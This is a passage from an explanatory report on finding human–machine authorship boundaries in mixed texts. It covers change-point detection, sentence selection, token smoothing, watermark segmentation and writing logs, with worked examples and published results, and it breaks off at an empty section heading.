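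Such differences between documents favor Li and colleagues' approach, because it compares sentences only with others in the same document. If every sentence in a legal text scores unusually high, the contrast between its segments is unaffected. But a change of style within one document can produce a false boundary. Suppose a person writes 40 sentences of personal narrative that average 0, followed by 40 sentences of formulaic technical description that average 0.5. The CUSUM between the two sections is √20 × 0.5, or 2.24, above the default threshold of 2.09 for 80 sentences. The program would report a boundary and label the technical section as machine text, because it has the higher average. Longer sections would make the false boundary more certain, since averaging reduces random noise but not a real difference in style.

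Machine averages may be even less stable than human ones. *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary* (2025), a paper that an AI system called DeepScientist produced under human supervision, reports that the statistical properties of machine text varied 73.8% more from segment to segment than those of human text. Such variation could produce false boundaries inside a single machine passage. Some would be harmless because the clustering step can give both parts the same label, but a large drop in the average could cause the program to label the lower part as human.

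The gap between the two averages also depends on the subject. *DivScore* (2025) reports that this gap often largely disappears in specialised fields, where a general language model may assign similarly low or similarly high probabilities to human and machine text. However, *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese texts, suggests that the fixed terms and conventions of legal writing may make machine text easier to recognise there than in more open-ended genres. A document that moves between subjects may therefore have boundaries that are easy to find in one section and very hard to find in another.

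The clustering step also assumes that both authors are present. Once the program reports a boundary, this step sorts the segments into two groups and normally labels one human and the other machine, even if one person wrote everything. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold will usually prevent false boundaries in a document with one author, but the proof again requires a stable average, and their generated test texts all had at least one boundary.

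*LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own versions of the vanilla and weighted methods, with a different rule for accepting boundaries, on human-only stories and news articles. These versions labelled 89.1% and 87.2% of the sentences correctly, so each marked more than one sentence in ten as machine text. Because a document without a reported boundary counted as entirely human, every error came from a false boundary, which forced the document to be divided into human and machine text.

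## How is the number of boundaries chosen, and what if one falls inside a sentence?

The number of boundaries is hard to choose because each additional proposed boundary makes the segments fit the scores better. The usual measure of fit is the residual, the sum of the squared differences between each sentence's score and the average of its segment. Splitting a segment never raises the residual, because each part gets its own average, and a document split after every sentence has a residual of zero. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026) point out in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* that choosing the best fit therefore leads to overfitting, which here means mistaking noise for changes of author.

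The earlier twelve-sentence text, in which a machine wrote sentences 5 to 8, shows the problem when its scores are slightly noisy. Suppose the human sentences alternate between scores of 0.1 and −0.1, and the machine sentences between 1.1 and 0.9.

| Cuts | Lowest residual | Residual term plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 2.12 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −25.3 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −16.7 |

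The residual drops sharply at two cuts, the correct number, and hardly changes at three. The last column comes from an information criterion, a formula that charges a fixed price for each segment:

criterion = n · log(Rₖ / n) + c · (k + 1)

n is the number of sentences, Rₖ is the lowest residual with k cuts, and c is the penalty, set to 10 in the table. The program chooses k = 2, which gives the lowest value.

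One cut scores worse than none, because a single cut cannot isolate a passage in the middle. A program that added cuts one at a time and stopped when the criterion got worse would therefore find no boundary. *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026), a general statistical paper, notes that penalties can lead to too few cuts when changes are frequent. Its method starts with too many candidate cuts and deletes them one by one as long as each deletion improves a criterion. In the example, this approach would delete the third cut and stop at two.

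The size of the penalty matters too. If the scores varied by 0.5 around their averages instead of 0.1, a penalty of 10 would outweigh the evidence, and the criterion would choose no cuts. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are standard starting points. For each quantity a model estimates, AIC adds a penalty of 2, and BIC adds log n for a document of n sentences. A new cut adds two quantities, its position and one more average, so in a document of 40 sentences its penalty is 4 under AIC and about 7.4 under BIC. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) shows that the ordinary AIC is too lenient for abrupt changes. The position alone should add 6, which brings the penalty for a cut to 8. Intuitively, a program can put a cut wherever noise most improves the fit, so a useless cut improves the fit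 more than other useless quantities do.

### Rewarding changes that last

LA-CPD, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, combines a penalty of this kind with a reward for cuts where the scores change and stay changed. Its detector is a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, that the researchers adapted on 4,000 pairs of human and machine sentences. It scores each sentence separately. For each number of cuts, the program then looks for the positions that minimise

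J = 1.25 · Σ V − 0.75 · Σ E

V is the residual of a segment, with each sentence weighted by its squared length. E, the reward for a cut, is the square of the weighted CUSUM statistic, computed over the six sentences on either side of the cut.

The window keeps a single odd sentence from looking like a boundary. Suppose all sentences have equal weight and one human sentence scores 1 among others that score 0. If E compared only the two sentences next to a cut, a cut beside the odd sentence would earn 0.5, as much as a cut at a true boundary. With six sentences on each side, the odd sentence earns 0.08 and the true boundary earns 3. The method seems to depend on the reward, since removing it lowered accuracy from 0.796 to 0.715, and shrinking the window to one sentence on each side lowered it to 0.702.

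To find the best positions without trying every combination, LA-CPD uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter stretches of text. Let Fₖ(e) be the lowest possible J for the first e sentences with k cuts. If the last cut comes after sentence t, then

Fₖ(e) = minimum over t of [ Fₖ₋₁(t) + 1.25 · V(t, e) − 0.75 · E(t) ]

where V(t, e) is the residual of the segment from sentence t + 1 to sentence e. Whatever the last cut is, the text before it must itself have the best possible cuts, and the program has already worked those out. The computing time grows with the square of the number of sentences.

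This gives one set of cuts for each k, and the program chooses among them using the criterion above with c = 10. It then sorts the segment averages into a human and a machine group, and removes any cut between segments with the same label. Because the program labels a document without cuts as human, it would mislabel a document written entirely by a machine whenever it correctly found no boundary. The test corpus contained no entirely machine-written documents.

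LA-CPD considers at most three cuts and requires every segment to have at least six sentences. Some such limit is necessary because, as the segments shrink towards single sentences, the residual approaches zero and its logarithm falls without bound. In the twelve-sentence example, eleven cuts would therefore score better than two. But three is also the largest number of boundaries in the researchers' test texts. With these settings, LA-CPD cannot find all the boundaries in a typical CoAuthor text, which has about ten between sentences.

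### Results on GPT-5.5 texts

Yang and colleagues built their corpus from human stories and news articles and used GPT-5.5 to write the machine passages. They tested on 1,000 texts, 200 from each of five conditions. The table compares LA-CPD with the weighted change-point method, which used the same sentence scores and kind of penalty. A predicted machine passage counts towards span F1 if its overlap with a true one exceeds 0.5. The last column shows LA-CPD's span F1 when given the true number of boundaries.

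| Condition | Accuracy, weighted | Accuracy, LA-CPD | Span F1, weighted | Span F1, LA-CPD | Span F1, number known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0: human only | 0.786 | 0.907 | – | – | – |
| B1: machine continues from a new sentence | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.749 | 0.768 | 0.945 |
| B2: machine continues from mid-sentence | 0.787 | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.813 | 0.935 |
| B3-2: human, machine, human | 0.633 | 0.714 | 0.280 | 0.338 | 0.456 |
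| B3-3: human, machine, human, machine | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.562 | 0.679 |
| All texts | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.552 | 0.600 | 0.736 |

Half of the overall gain in accuracy comes from the human-only texts, where LA-CPD reported fewer false passages. On texts with one clean boundary, the two methods were equally accurate.

The comparison is also not quite equal, because the weighted method used a penalty of 8 per cut and LA-CPD used 10. When LA-CPD also used 8, its accuracy was still 0.795, but its WindowDiff rose from 0.231 to 0.267, almost the same as the weighted method's 0.270. The improvement in boundary placement therefore seems to come mainly from the higher penalty. With the ordinary AIC penalty of 4 per cut, span F1 was slightly higher (0.614) but WindowDiff was much worse (0.321), because the program found more of the true passages and also reported more false boundaries.

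Knowing the true number of boundaries raised overall accuracy to 0.866. In B1 it removed most of the errors in span F1, so the main difficulty there was deciding how many boundaries to place. In B3-2 it helped much less, and accuracy stayed at 0.714. Part of the reason may be that LA-CPD cannot mark a passage shorter than six sentences, while the corpus allowed machine passages as short as 40 tokens, which is two or three ordinary sentences. LA-CPD's overlap with a three-sentence passage is therefore at most 3/6, which does not count as a match.

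Results on other data were uneven. On news articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had continued, accuracy and span F1 were both 0.922. On encyclopedia passages continued by the same model, accuracy was 0.552 and span F1 was 0.040. With the true number of boundaries, the same sentence scores gave an accuracy of 0.894 and a span F1 of 0.918, so the failure came from estimating that number. On RoFT passages, span F1 was 0.194, and using the true number raised it only to 0.448. On the school essays with one to three boundaries, span F1 was 0.532, and simple voting among neighbouring sentences did better. A penalty that suits one collection can evidently fail on another, and a user with a single document has no true count to check the estimate against.

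### Selecting sentences without counting boundaries

*PaLD* (Partial-LLM Detector; Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2025) avoids choosing a number of boundaries. It estimates how much of a text a machine wrote and, separately, selects the sentences the machine most probably wrote. The boundaries fall wherever a selected sentence meets an unselected one.

To estimate the share, PaLD gives the whole text a single detector score. The researchers had GPT-4o fill in missing sentences in human texts, recorded the machine-written share of each result, and measured how the scores were distributed at each share. Bayes' rule turns this around:

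P(share | score) ∝ P(score | share) · P(share)

The last factor is an assumption, made before seeing the text, about which shares are likely. The researchers chose one that gives more weight to shares in the middle of the range. PaLD reports the most probable share and an interval around it.

PaLD's estimates of the machine-written share were off by an average of 11.6 percentage points on stories and 13.7 on restaurant and business reviews. The best alternative, a model trained to predict the share directly, was off by 18.6 and 17.5. On stories, PaLD's intervals contained the true share 84% of the time but spanned 38.5 percentage points on average, so an estimate of 50% might come with a range of roughly 31% to 69%. On stories written entirely by people, PaLD estimated on average that a machine had written about 14%.

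To select sentences, PaLD tries every way of dividing them into two sets. It joins the sentences in each set into one text, scores both texts, and picks the division with the largest difference:

f(S) = T(sentences in S) − T(all other sentences)

T is the detector score, and S is the set of sentences that PaLD marks as machine-written. The sentences in S are joined into one text and the remaining sentences into another. If S contains exactly the machine-written sentences, the first text is all machine and the second all human, so the difference between their scores should be largest. The detector's scores are also steadier on these joined texts because they are longer than single sentences.

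The drawback is the number of possible sets. PaLD leaves out the two cases in which one side is empty, so n sentences give 2ⁿ − 2 possibilities, or 1,022 for ten sentences and more than a million for twenty. A ten-sentence text took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. A greedy version took 2.1 seconds. It starts with the best sentence and keeps adding the next best while the difference grows.

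| Method | Sentences correct, stories | Whole set correct, stories | Sentences correct, reviews | Whole set correct, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 82.6% | 25.2% | 80.1% | 24.7% |
| Greedy search | 74.1% | 7.1% | 73.3% | 6.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, each sentence separately | 65.1% | 6.3% | 62.4% | 5.4% |

Getting the whole set right is hard, since guessing would succeed in about one text in a thousand. The full search made at least one mistake in three out of four texts.

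How much the search helps depends on the detector. When a RoBERTa classifier labelled each sentence separately, sentence accuracy was 63.5%. It rose to 79.8% when PaLD used the classifier's scores. With Fast-DetectGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.3%. The researchers had trained the RoBERTa classifier on whole texts, which may explain why it gained so much from scoring joined sentences.

PaLD also has to mark at least one sentence as machine-written and leave at least one unmarked. On ten-sentence human texts, it labelled 90% of the sentences correctly, the highest score possible under this rule, so it wrongly marked exactly one sentence in each text. The search does not favour giving neighbouring sentences the same author. That suits the researchers' test texts, in which the machine sentences were placed at random, but it can produce stray labels within a long passage. This may be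 why Li and colleagues found that PaLD reported too many boundaries on texts that had only one.

PaLD's selection of sentences transferred less well than its share estimate. With a detector trained on stories by GPT-4o, PaLD labelled 62.3% of sentences correctly in encyclopedia articles, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which labels each sentence separately. On news articles that GPT-2 had continued, PaLD's accuracy was 47.7%.

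Lei and colleagues also tested PaLD on units that do not match the true segments, by making it label sentences in pairs when authorship could change between any two sentences. Accuracy on stories fell from 82.6% to 70.6%, because a pair with two authors has no correct label. A sentence has the same problem when authorship changes partway through it, as in condition B2 of Yang and colleagues' corpus.

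### Scoring every token

Smaller units solve this problem but bring back the noise. Lu and colleagues score every token and replace each score with an average over the tokens around it. The method needs no labelled mixed texts, and a boundary can fall anywhere. It is hard to decide how many tokens to average.

Suppose that human tokens score 0 on average and machine tokens score 1, and consider the second token of a long machine passage. A window of nine tokens centred on it includes three human tokens, so the average without any noise is 6/9, or 0.67, instead of 1. A window of three tokens includes no human tokens and has the correct average, but it does less to reduce the noise. If the scores are independent, the expected squared error with a window of n tokens is

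π² + σ² / n

where π is the proportion of tokens in the window by the other author and σ is the typical noise in one token's score. (If the gap between the two averages is not 1, π² must be multiplied by the square of the gap.) Lu and colleagues prove a similar limit for scores that depend on one another.

| Window | Human tokens in it | Average without noise | Squared error, σ = 0.5 | Squared error, σ = 2.8 |
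|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.61 |
| 9 tokens | 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 15 tokens | 6 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The narrow window is best when there is little noise, and the widest is best when there is a lot, even though two-fifths of its tokens have the wrong author. The noisy case is the realistic one, because if the scores follow a bell curve, σ = 2.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60 for single tokens, which Lu and colleagues measured on stories.

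Giving nearby tokens more weight reduces the error at a boundary. Lu and colleagues prefer triangular weights, which decline steadily with distance. For a nine-token window, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each divided by 25. The three human tokens in the example have a combined weight of 6/25, so the average is 0.76 instead of 0.67. The weighted average is slightly noisier because it relies more heavily on a few tokens.

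The best width also varies within a document, since a wide window does harm only near a boundary. Lu and colleagues therefore choose a width for each token with Lepski's rule, a statistical method from the 1990s. For each candidate width, the program computes the average and an interval that reflects its uncertainty. It starts with the narrowest window and keeps widening as long as all the intervals so far have some value in common. For one token, the intervals might be:

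| Window | Interval | Values shared with all narrower windows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 0.40 to 1.60 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| 15 tokens | 0.55 to 1.35 | 0.55 to 1.35 |
| 31 tokens | 0.45 to 1.05 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| 63 tokens | 0.10 to 0.50 | none |

The rule chooses a window of 31 tokens. The average over 63 tokens differs from the others by more than noise alone should cause, so that window has probably crossed a boundary. Lu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include independent scores, the expected error is at most a constant multiple of the error the best candidate width could guarantee, plus a small term.

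After smoothing, the program picks the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups and labels the higher group as machine text. A boundary appears wherever the smoothed scores cross the threshold, so the program doesn't choose the number of boundaries separately.

### How well token-level smoothing works

Lu and colleagues used four datasets and three patterns of collaboration. In the first pattern, they divided human stories, news articles and essays into blocks of equal length, kept a random number of sentences at the start of each block, and had a model write the rest. In the second, authorship changed after randomly chosen sentences. The third was the real co-writing in the fourth dataset, CoAuthor.

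The stories show when adapting the width helps. The table gives the median AUROC per document when the machine text comes from Gemma-2B, a small open model.

| Block length | Single tokens | 15 tokens, equal weights | 15 tokens, triangular weights | Lepski's rule | Best width for each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentences | 0.614 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| 4 sentences | 0.603 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
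| 16 sentences | 0.604 | 0.887 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.969 |

Averaging of any kind gives most of the improvement. Lepski's rule added a little in long blocks and nothing in short ones, where a fixed window with equal weights did best. The last column uses the true labels to pick one triangular window width per document, so it shows how much a better choice of width could help. The difference was large on essays with 16-sentence blocks, where Lepski's rule scored 0.739 and the best width scored 0.846.

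The researchers then used text from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5. When authorship changed in four-sentence blocks, the method scored between 0.842 and 0.887 and was the best of six methods in eight of nine combinations of model and genre. When authorship changed at random points, it scored between 0.798 and 0.849 and was best in seven of nine. The trained competing methods had been trained on reviews containing text by GPT-5-nano, so both the genre and the generator were new to them, as would often be the case in practice.

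In all of these artificial texts, however, authorship changed only between sentences. Of the four datasets, only CoAuthor tests the method's main advantage, because its writers could edit the middle of a suggestion. The method's AUROC on CoAuthor was 0.765, compared with 0.703 for TriBERT, 0.668 for the greedy version of PaLD and 0.491 for a token-labelling DeBERTa, which did no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues did not report separate results for sentences with two authors, so the method's lead could come from sentences with only one. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold or the number of passages the program marks, so a method can score well and still produce a fragmented result.

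The method takes about three seconds on a 1,300-token document, which is fast enough for ordinary use. As a demonstration, Lu and colleagues kept the first half of a well-known computer science abstract and had GPT-5 write the rest. The program labelled 204 of the 216 tokens correctly and mistook the other 12, all human, for machine text. On the full original abstract, it marked no tokens as machine text.

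Smoothing works only if each author writes several tokens in a row. If a person replaces one word in a machine sentence with a single-token word, that token has only one-eighth of the weight in a 15-token triangular window. Without noise, the smoothed score at that position would be 0.875, well above a threshold halfway between the two authors. Lepski's rule would rarely help, because a single token's score is too uncertain to show a reliable difference from the average around it.

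## What do watermarks and writing records add?

Every method described so far infers authorship from the finished text. Watermarks and writing records add evidence created while the text is being written. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider embeds in its model's output, and anyone with the provider's secret key can check for it later. A writing record is a log of changes to a document, such as a word processor's version history.

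### How a key leaves a trace

Some watermarks change the probabilities from which a model samples its next token. A red-green watermark uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then makes the tokens on the green list slightly more probable. Watermarked text therefore contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Li, Li and Zhang (2024) object in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* that changing the probabilities can make the model's writing worse.

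Other watermarks leave the probabilities alone and replace only the source of randomness. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model writes the token with the largest value of

U^(1/P)

where P is the token's probability. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The resulting values are 0.32 and 0.77, so the model writes "grey". Over many such choices "overcast" would still win 60% of the time, so a reader notices nothing.

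Someone with the key can recompute the number for "grey", U, and convert it to a p-value, 1 − U, which here is 0.1. A person writes without the key, so the p-values of human tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Watermarked tokens tend to have smaller p-values, averaging 0.33 if the model had two equally likely tokens to choose from and 0.09 if it had ten. If only one token was possible, the average is 0.5, as in human text, because the key couldn't affect the choice.

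Unlike ordinary detector scores, p-values for human-written text don't shift when the writer changes subject or style. But a machine-written passage full of fixed names and formulas may look unmarked, and so may text from any model without this watermark.

### Finding the marked passages

Li, Li and Zhang use p-values to divide a text into marked and unmarked segments. Because a single token's p-value is so noisy, they compute one for the 20 or so tokens around each position. They measure how well those tokens match the key, then repeat the measurement with T random keys:

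p = (1 + number of random keys that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

The key in this scheme is a long sequence of random values. The program compares each window of text with every part of the key, because an inserted or deleted word shifts all the text after it. If a window matches the true key better than it matches any of 999 random keys, its p-value is 0.001.

A boundary should separate evenly spread p-values from small ones. For a text with m positions, the program scores a cut after position τ as

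S(τ) = τ(m − τ) / m^(3/2) · max over t of | F₁(t) − F₂(t) |

F₁(t) is the share of p-values before the cut that are no larger than t, and F₂(t) is the corresponding share after it. The largest gap between the two over all t is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If 5% of the p-values before a cut and 90% of those after it are at most 0.05, the distance is at least 0.85. The factor in front keeps cuts near the ends of the text from scoring highest through noise alone. In a 500-token text, this factor is 5.6 for a cut in the middle and 0.9 for a cut after token 20.

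To find several boundaries, the program repeats this over a systematic set of overlapping intervals of different lengths, the shortest being 50 tokens. As in the change-point methods for ordinary scores, it accepts the boundary from the narrowest interval that passes a test. The test must account for neighbouring windows sharing most of their tokens, which makes their p-values rise and fall together even without a boundary. The program cuts the series of p-values into blocks of 20, then draws blocks at random and joins them into new series. This block bootstrap keeps the similarity between neighbours but scrambles the position of any real change. A boundary passes if few of the scrambled series contain an equally strong one.

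For a text with one boundary, Li, Li and Zhang prove that the error is at most of the order of

√( m · B · log(m/B) ) / D

where B is the window length and D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sides. With 500 tokens and a window of 20, the square root is about 179, and the proof leaves the constant in front of it unspecified. The formula therefore says little about one short document. It does show that the error shrinks relative to the text as the text gets longer. With 2,000 tokens, the limit is 2.4 times as large although the text is four times as long.

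The experiments used 500-token texts by GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, with 100 prompts in each setting. Some texts were watermarked throughout, and the others had one, two or four boundaries. Aaronson's scheme gave more accurate segments and fewer false boundaries than inverse transform sampling, another watermarking scheme. In one GPT-2 text watermarked throughout with inverse transform sampling, the program reported a false boundary near token 157 because the watermark was weak there. Results were worse with four boundaries than with one or two. A later paper on the same approach, *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), shows a Llama text with boundaries at tokens 100, 200, 300 and 400, and the program placed a boundary close to each.

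Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, look for whole marked passages instead of separate boundaries. Their program, WISER, converts the key's number for each token into a score that is higher in marked text. It divides a text of n tokens into blocks of about √n, keeps the blocks whose total scores are too high to be chance, joins neighbouring ones and discards very short runs. It then adjusts the ends of each passage to minimise the sum, over all tokens outside the passage, of

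score − human average − a small allowance

Marked tokens left outside the passage usually add to this sum, which favours a longer passage, while unmarked tokens left outside usually subtract from it because of the allowance, which favours a shorter one. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

In the main test, six models continued 200 news prompts for 2,500 tokens each, and every text contained five watermarked passages. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B with the Gumbel-max watermark. Overlap is calculated the same way as span F1, so 1 is a perfect match. The Rand index is the share of token pairs that are in the same segment in both the true and predicted segmentations, or in different segments in both.

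| Method | Overlap | Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| WISER | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Aligator | 0.87 | 0.988 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.47 | 0.854 |
| Li, Li and Zhang | 0.45 | 0.981 |

The last row shows how misleading a Rand index can be. In a text with many segments, most pairs of tokens belong to different segments, and even a rough segmentation separates most of them. Li, Li and Zhang evaluated their method with this index, so their results may make it look more useful than an editor would find it.

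WISER needs both the marked passages and the gaps between them to be longer than its blocks. In simulations with three marked passages, it almost never found the right number of passages when the gaps were much shorter than √n, where n is the document's length in tokens, and almost always did when they were much longer. For a 2,500-token document, √n is 50 tokens, or two to three sentences. For 10,000 tokens it is 100, so a passage of a given length becomes harder to locate as the document grows. In the main test, the models also wrote the unmarked text, and nobody had edited the marked passages.

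### What editing does to a watermark

Replacing words in a watermarked text destroys evidence at more positions than the ones replaced. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a watermark in which each token's random numbers depend on the three tokens before it. If a person replaces one token, the evidence disappears there and at the next three positions, even though the machine wrote those three. A position keeps its evidence only if its own token and the three before it are intact. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves evidence at no more than about 66% of positions, replacing 20% leaves it at 41%, and replacing 40% leaves it at 13%. Moving a whole sentence does much less harm, because only the first few tokens after each join lose their context.

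The program SPOT looks for scattered tokens that still carry the watermark, instead of unbroken passages. It marks every token whose p-value is below a cutoff, and uses the highest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of tokens marked by chance below a chosen limit. Suppose half of the 400 tokens in a text still carry the watermark. The other 200 should produce about two p-values below 0.01, so if SPOT marks 20 tokens at that cutoff, it estimates that 10% of them were marked by chance.

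In the experiment, OPT-1.3B continued 1,000 news texts by 400 tokens each, and a program then replaced, inserted or deleted between 10% and 40% of the tokens at random. SPOT found about 43% of the surviving tokens and WISER 18% to 20%, with settings that falsely marked at most 5% of the other tokens. These figures are for a temperature setting of 1. Lower temperatures make a model's choices less varied, and SPOT found only 20% of the surviving tokens at 0.7 and 11% to 12% at 0.5. The researchers tuned every method on these texts, so results on a new document would probably be worse.

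In a 400-token text with 20% of its tokens replaced, about 164 positions still carry evidence. At these rates, with a temperature of 1, the program would correctly mark about 71 of those positions and falsely mark up to 12 others. At a temperature of 0.5, if it found 12% of them, it would correctly mark about 20 and could falsely mark nearly 12 others, so more than a third of the marks might be wrong. Even the correct marks would cover only a small part of the 320 tokens that the machine wrote.

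A better program could not remove this difficulty entirely. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for rules that judge each position separately, reliably finding even one surviving token is harder than detecting that some survive. Detection can add up weak evidence from the whole text, while locating a token requires strong evidence at its position. Rules of this kind also cannot find nearly all surviving tokens without wrongly marking many other tokens. The proof doesn't cover methods that use neighbouring positions, which could do better when the machine's words appear in long runs.

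Human revision is less random than these edits. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested watermarked passages that people had paraphrased, combining each writer's texts to measure how many tokens detection required. With about 800 tokens, the watermark could be detected with great confidence for almost every writer. Two writers had changed the wording so little that 250 tokens were enough, while one strong paraphraser had not written enough for reliable detection. *I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023) also reports high detection rates for one scheme after a program replaced 40% of the tokens. These experiments tested whether a text contained a watermark but did not locate the machine's words within it.

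Thorough rewriting can remove a watermark. *CORE-BREW* (2026) introduces a watermark designed to withstand moderate edits, but states that paraphrasing can eventually destroy it and most other token-level watermarks. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word.

### Who watermarks text in 2026

Google watermarks text from Gemini with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a version of the same system. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026 carry the watermark worldwide, and the company is working to add it to older ones. The marking rules in the EU's AI Act took effect on that date. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that have signed a code of practice for complying with the rules.

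A company that has signed the EU's AI transparency code may not yet mark its text. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published in June, describes marks for images but mentions no watermark for text. The code also exempts text under 200 tokens, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), so a single pasted paragraph may carry no mark. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can usually leave the watermark out, because they control how the model picks tokens.

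Few readers can check a text for a watermark. Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that Anthropic had promised a detection service in August, but that in late November most people still could not test a text for Claude's watermark. Providers closely guard their detectors and keys. Even an open service might not help an editor find boundaries, because the methods above need a value for every token or short window, and the service might return only one probability for the whole document. An editor could submit passages separately, but detection works poorly on short ones. The published tests of localization also used watermarks other than Claude's and much smaller models. In slides for their paper, Li, Li and Zhang note that text from more advanced models tends to be more predictable, which makes a watermark harder to detect.

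A watermark also doesn't show how the model was involved. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. When Claude translates a person's writing, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases drafted by people could acquire a mark when Claude cleans them up. In response to a similar concern, Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the text may contain too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected.

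### Records of the writing process

Writing records can settle some of these cases because they preserve earlier states of the document. A version history stores the text at certain moments. If a 300-word paragraph is missing from one version and complete in the next, the writer may have pasted or typed it between the two. A keystroke log, like the one behind CoAuthor, is more detailed because it records every change and when it happened. Authorship-tracking tools typically combine such a log with a record of pasted text and label each passage by how it entered the document.

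A complete writing log can locate a boundary to the exact character. If a person pastes in a machine draft and revises it, the log contains the draft and every change, including deletions. No analysis of style can recover that much.

However, a log records how words entered a document, and the person who typed them may not have composed them. The table compares logs with watermarks, assuming that the model's output is watermarked and that the log covers only the writer's editor.

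| What the writer did | Watermark | Keystroke log |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted a machine paragraph | Present | One large paste |
| Retyped the paragraph word for word | Present | Ordinary typing |
| Had a model translate their own draft | Present throughout | The draft, if written in the editor, then a paste |
| Wrote up a chatbot's outline in their own words | Absent | Ordinary typing |

If someone retypes machine text instead of pasting it, the log shows typing rather than a paste, but the watermark remains because the words are the same. The timing may still look suspicious, because someone copying from another screen may pause and revise less than someone composing. But a person typing up a handwritten draft could produce the same pattern, and a program can imitate pauses and corrections. Neither the watermark nor the log shows that an argument or outline came from a chatbot, unless the record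 includes the chat, as in Jelson and colleagues' study of student essays.

A paste is also ambiguous, because it could come from a chatbot, a website or the writer's own notes, and a log that stores only the pasted words can't show which. Dycke and colleagues could discard texts with long pastes from outside their editor, but a teacher who finds one in a student's essay has to ask where it came from.

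Logs are also intrusive. They can contain sentences the writer deleted, private text pasted by mistake and the times of day the writer worked. Typing rhythm may suggest an injury or disability and can help identify someone across documents. Anthropic says its watermark, by contrast, carries no information about the user. A tool that stored only the time and length of each paste would expose much less, but its record could not show how a person had revised a machine draft. Some writers will have no log because they worked on paper, used another program or refused to be monitored, so a missing log is not evidence that a machine wrote the text.

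## Is a machine draft still detectable after a person revises it?

Without a watermark or a writing record, a reader must judge a revised machine draft by its words alone. The easiest task is to decide whether a model wrote the first version of the document as a whole. In some experiments, people's revisions hardly affected how well detectors did this, while in others detectors missed many more drafts once people had revised them.

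### How revision weakens the signal

A document's detector score is roughly an average over its tokens. After a revision, it combines the tokens the reviser kept with those the reviser supplied:

S = (1 − r) · m + r · h

Here r is the share of tokens that are new, m is the average score of the kept tokens, and h is the average score of the new tokens. If kept tokens score 1, like other machine text, and new tokens score 0, like other human text, a draft with 30% new tokens scores 0.7.

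The table shows the effect on detection in an idealised case where document scores for human texts and machine drafts each follow a bell curve. On average, unrevised machine drafts score three standard deviations above human texts. Recall is the share of machine drafts a detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

| New tokens | Gap, in standard deviations | AUROC | Recall |
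|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.93 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.66 | 15% |

Recall falls much faster than AUROC. When half of the tokens are new, AUROC is still a respectable 0.86, but the detector misses more than half of the drafts. Recall is more useful than AUROC to a teacher who wants to avoid false accusations.

Length can compensate for revision because the scores of longer texts vary less. The gap in the table is proportional to (1 − r) · √n for a text of n tokens, so a half-rewritten draft has to be four times as long as an unrevised one to be equally detectable.

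In real revisions, a change also affects the scores of later words that the reviser left alone. If someone shortens "plays a crucial role in" to "matters for", the next noun may become harder to predict even though the model wrote it. The reviser's own words can also score like machine text. Correcting an awkward phrase or swapping a rare word for a common one may make the draft more predictable. Cutting a draft in half adds no new tokens and may barely change the average score, but the shorter text gives a noisier score.

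### Revising for style and revising for acceptance

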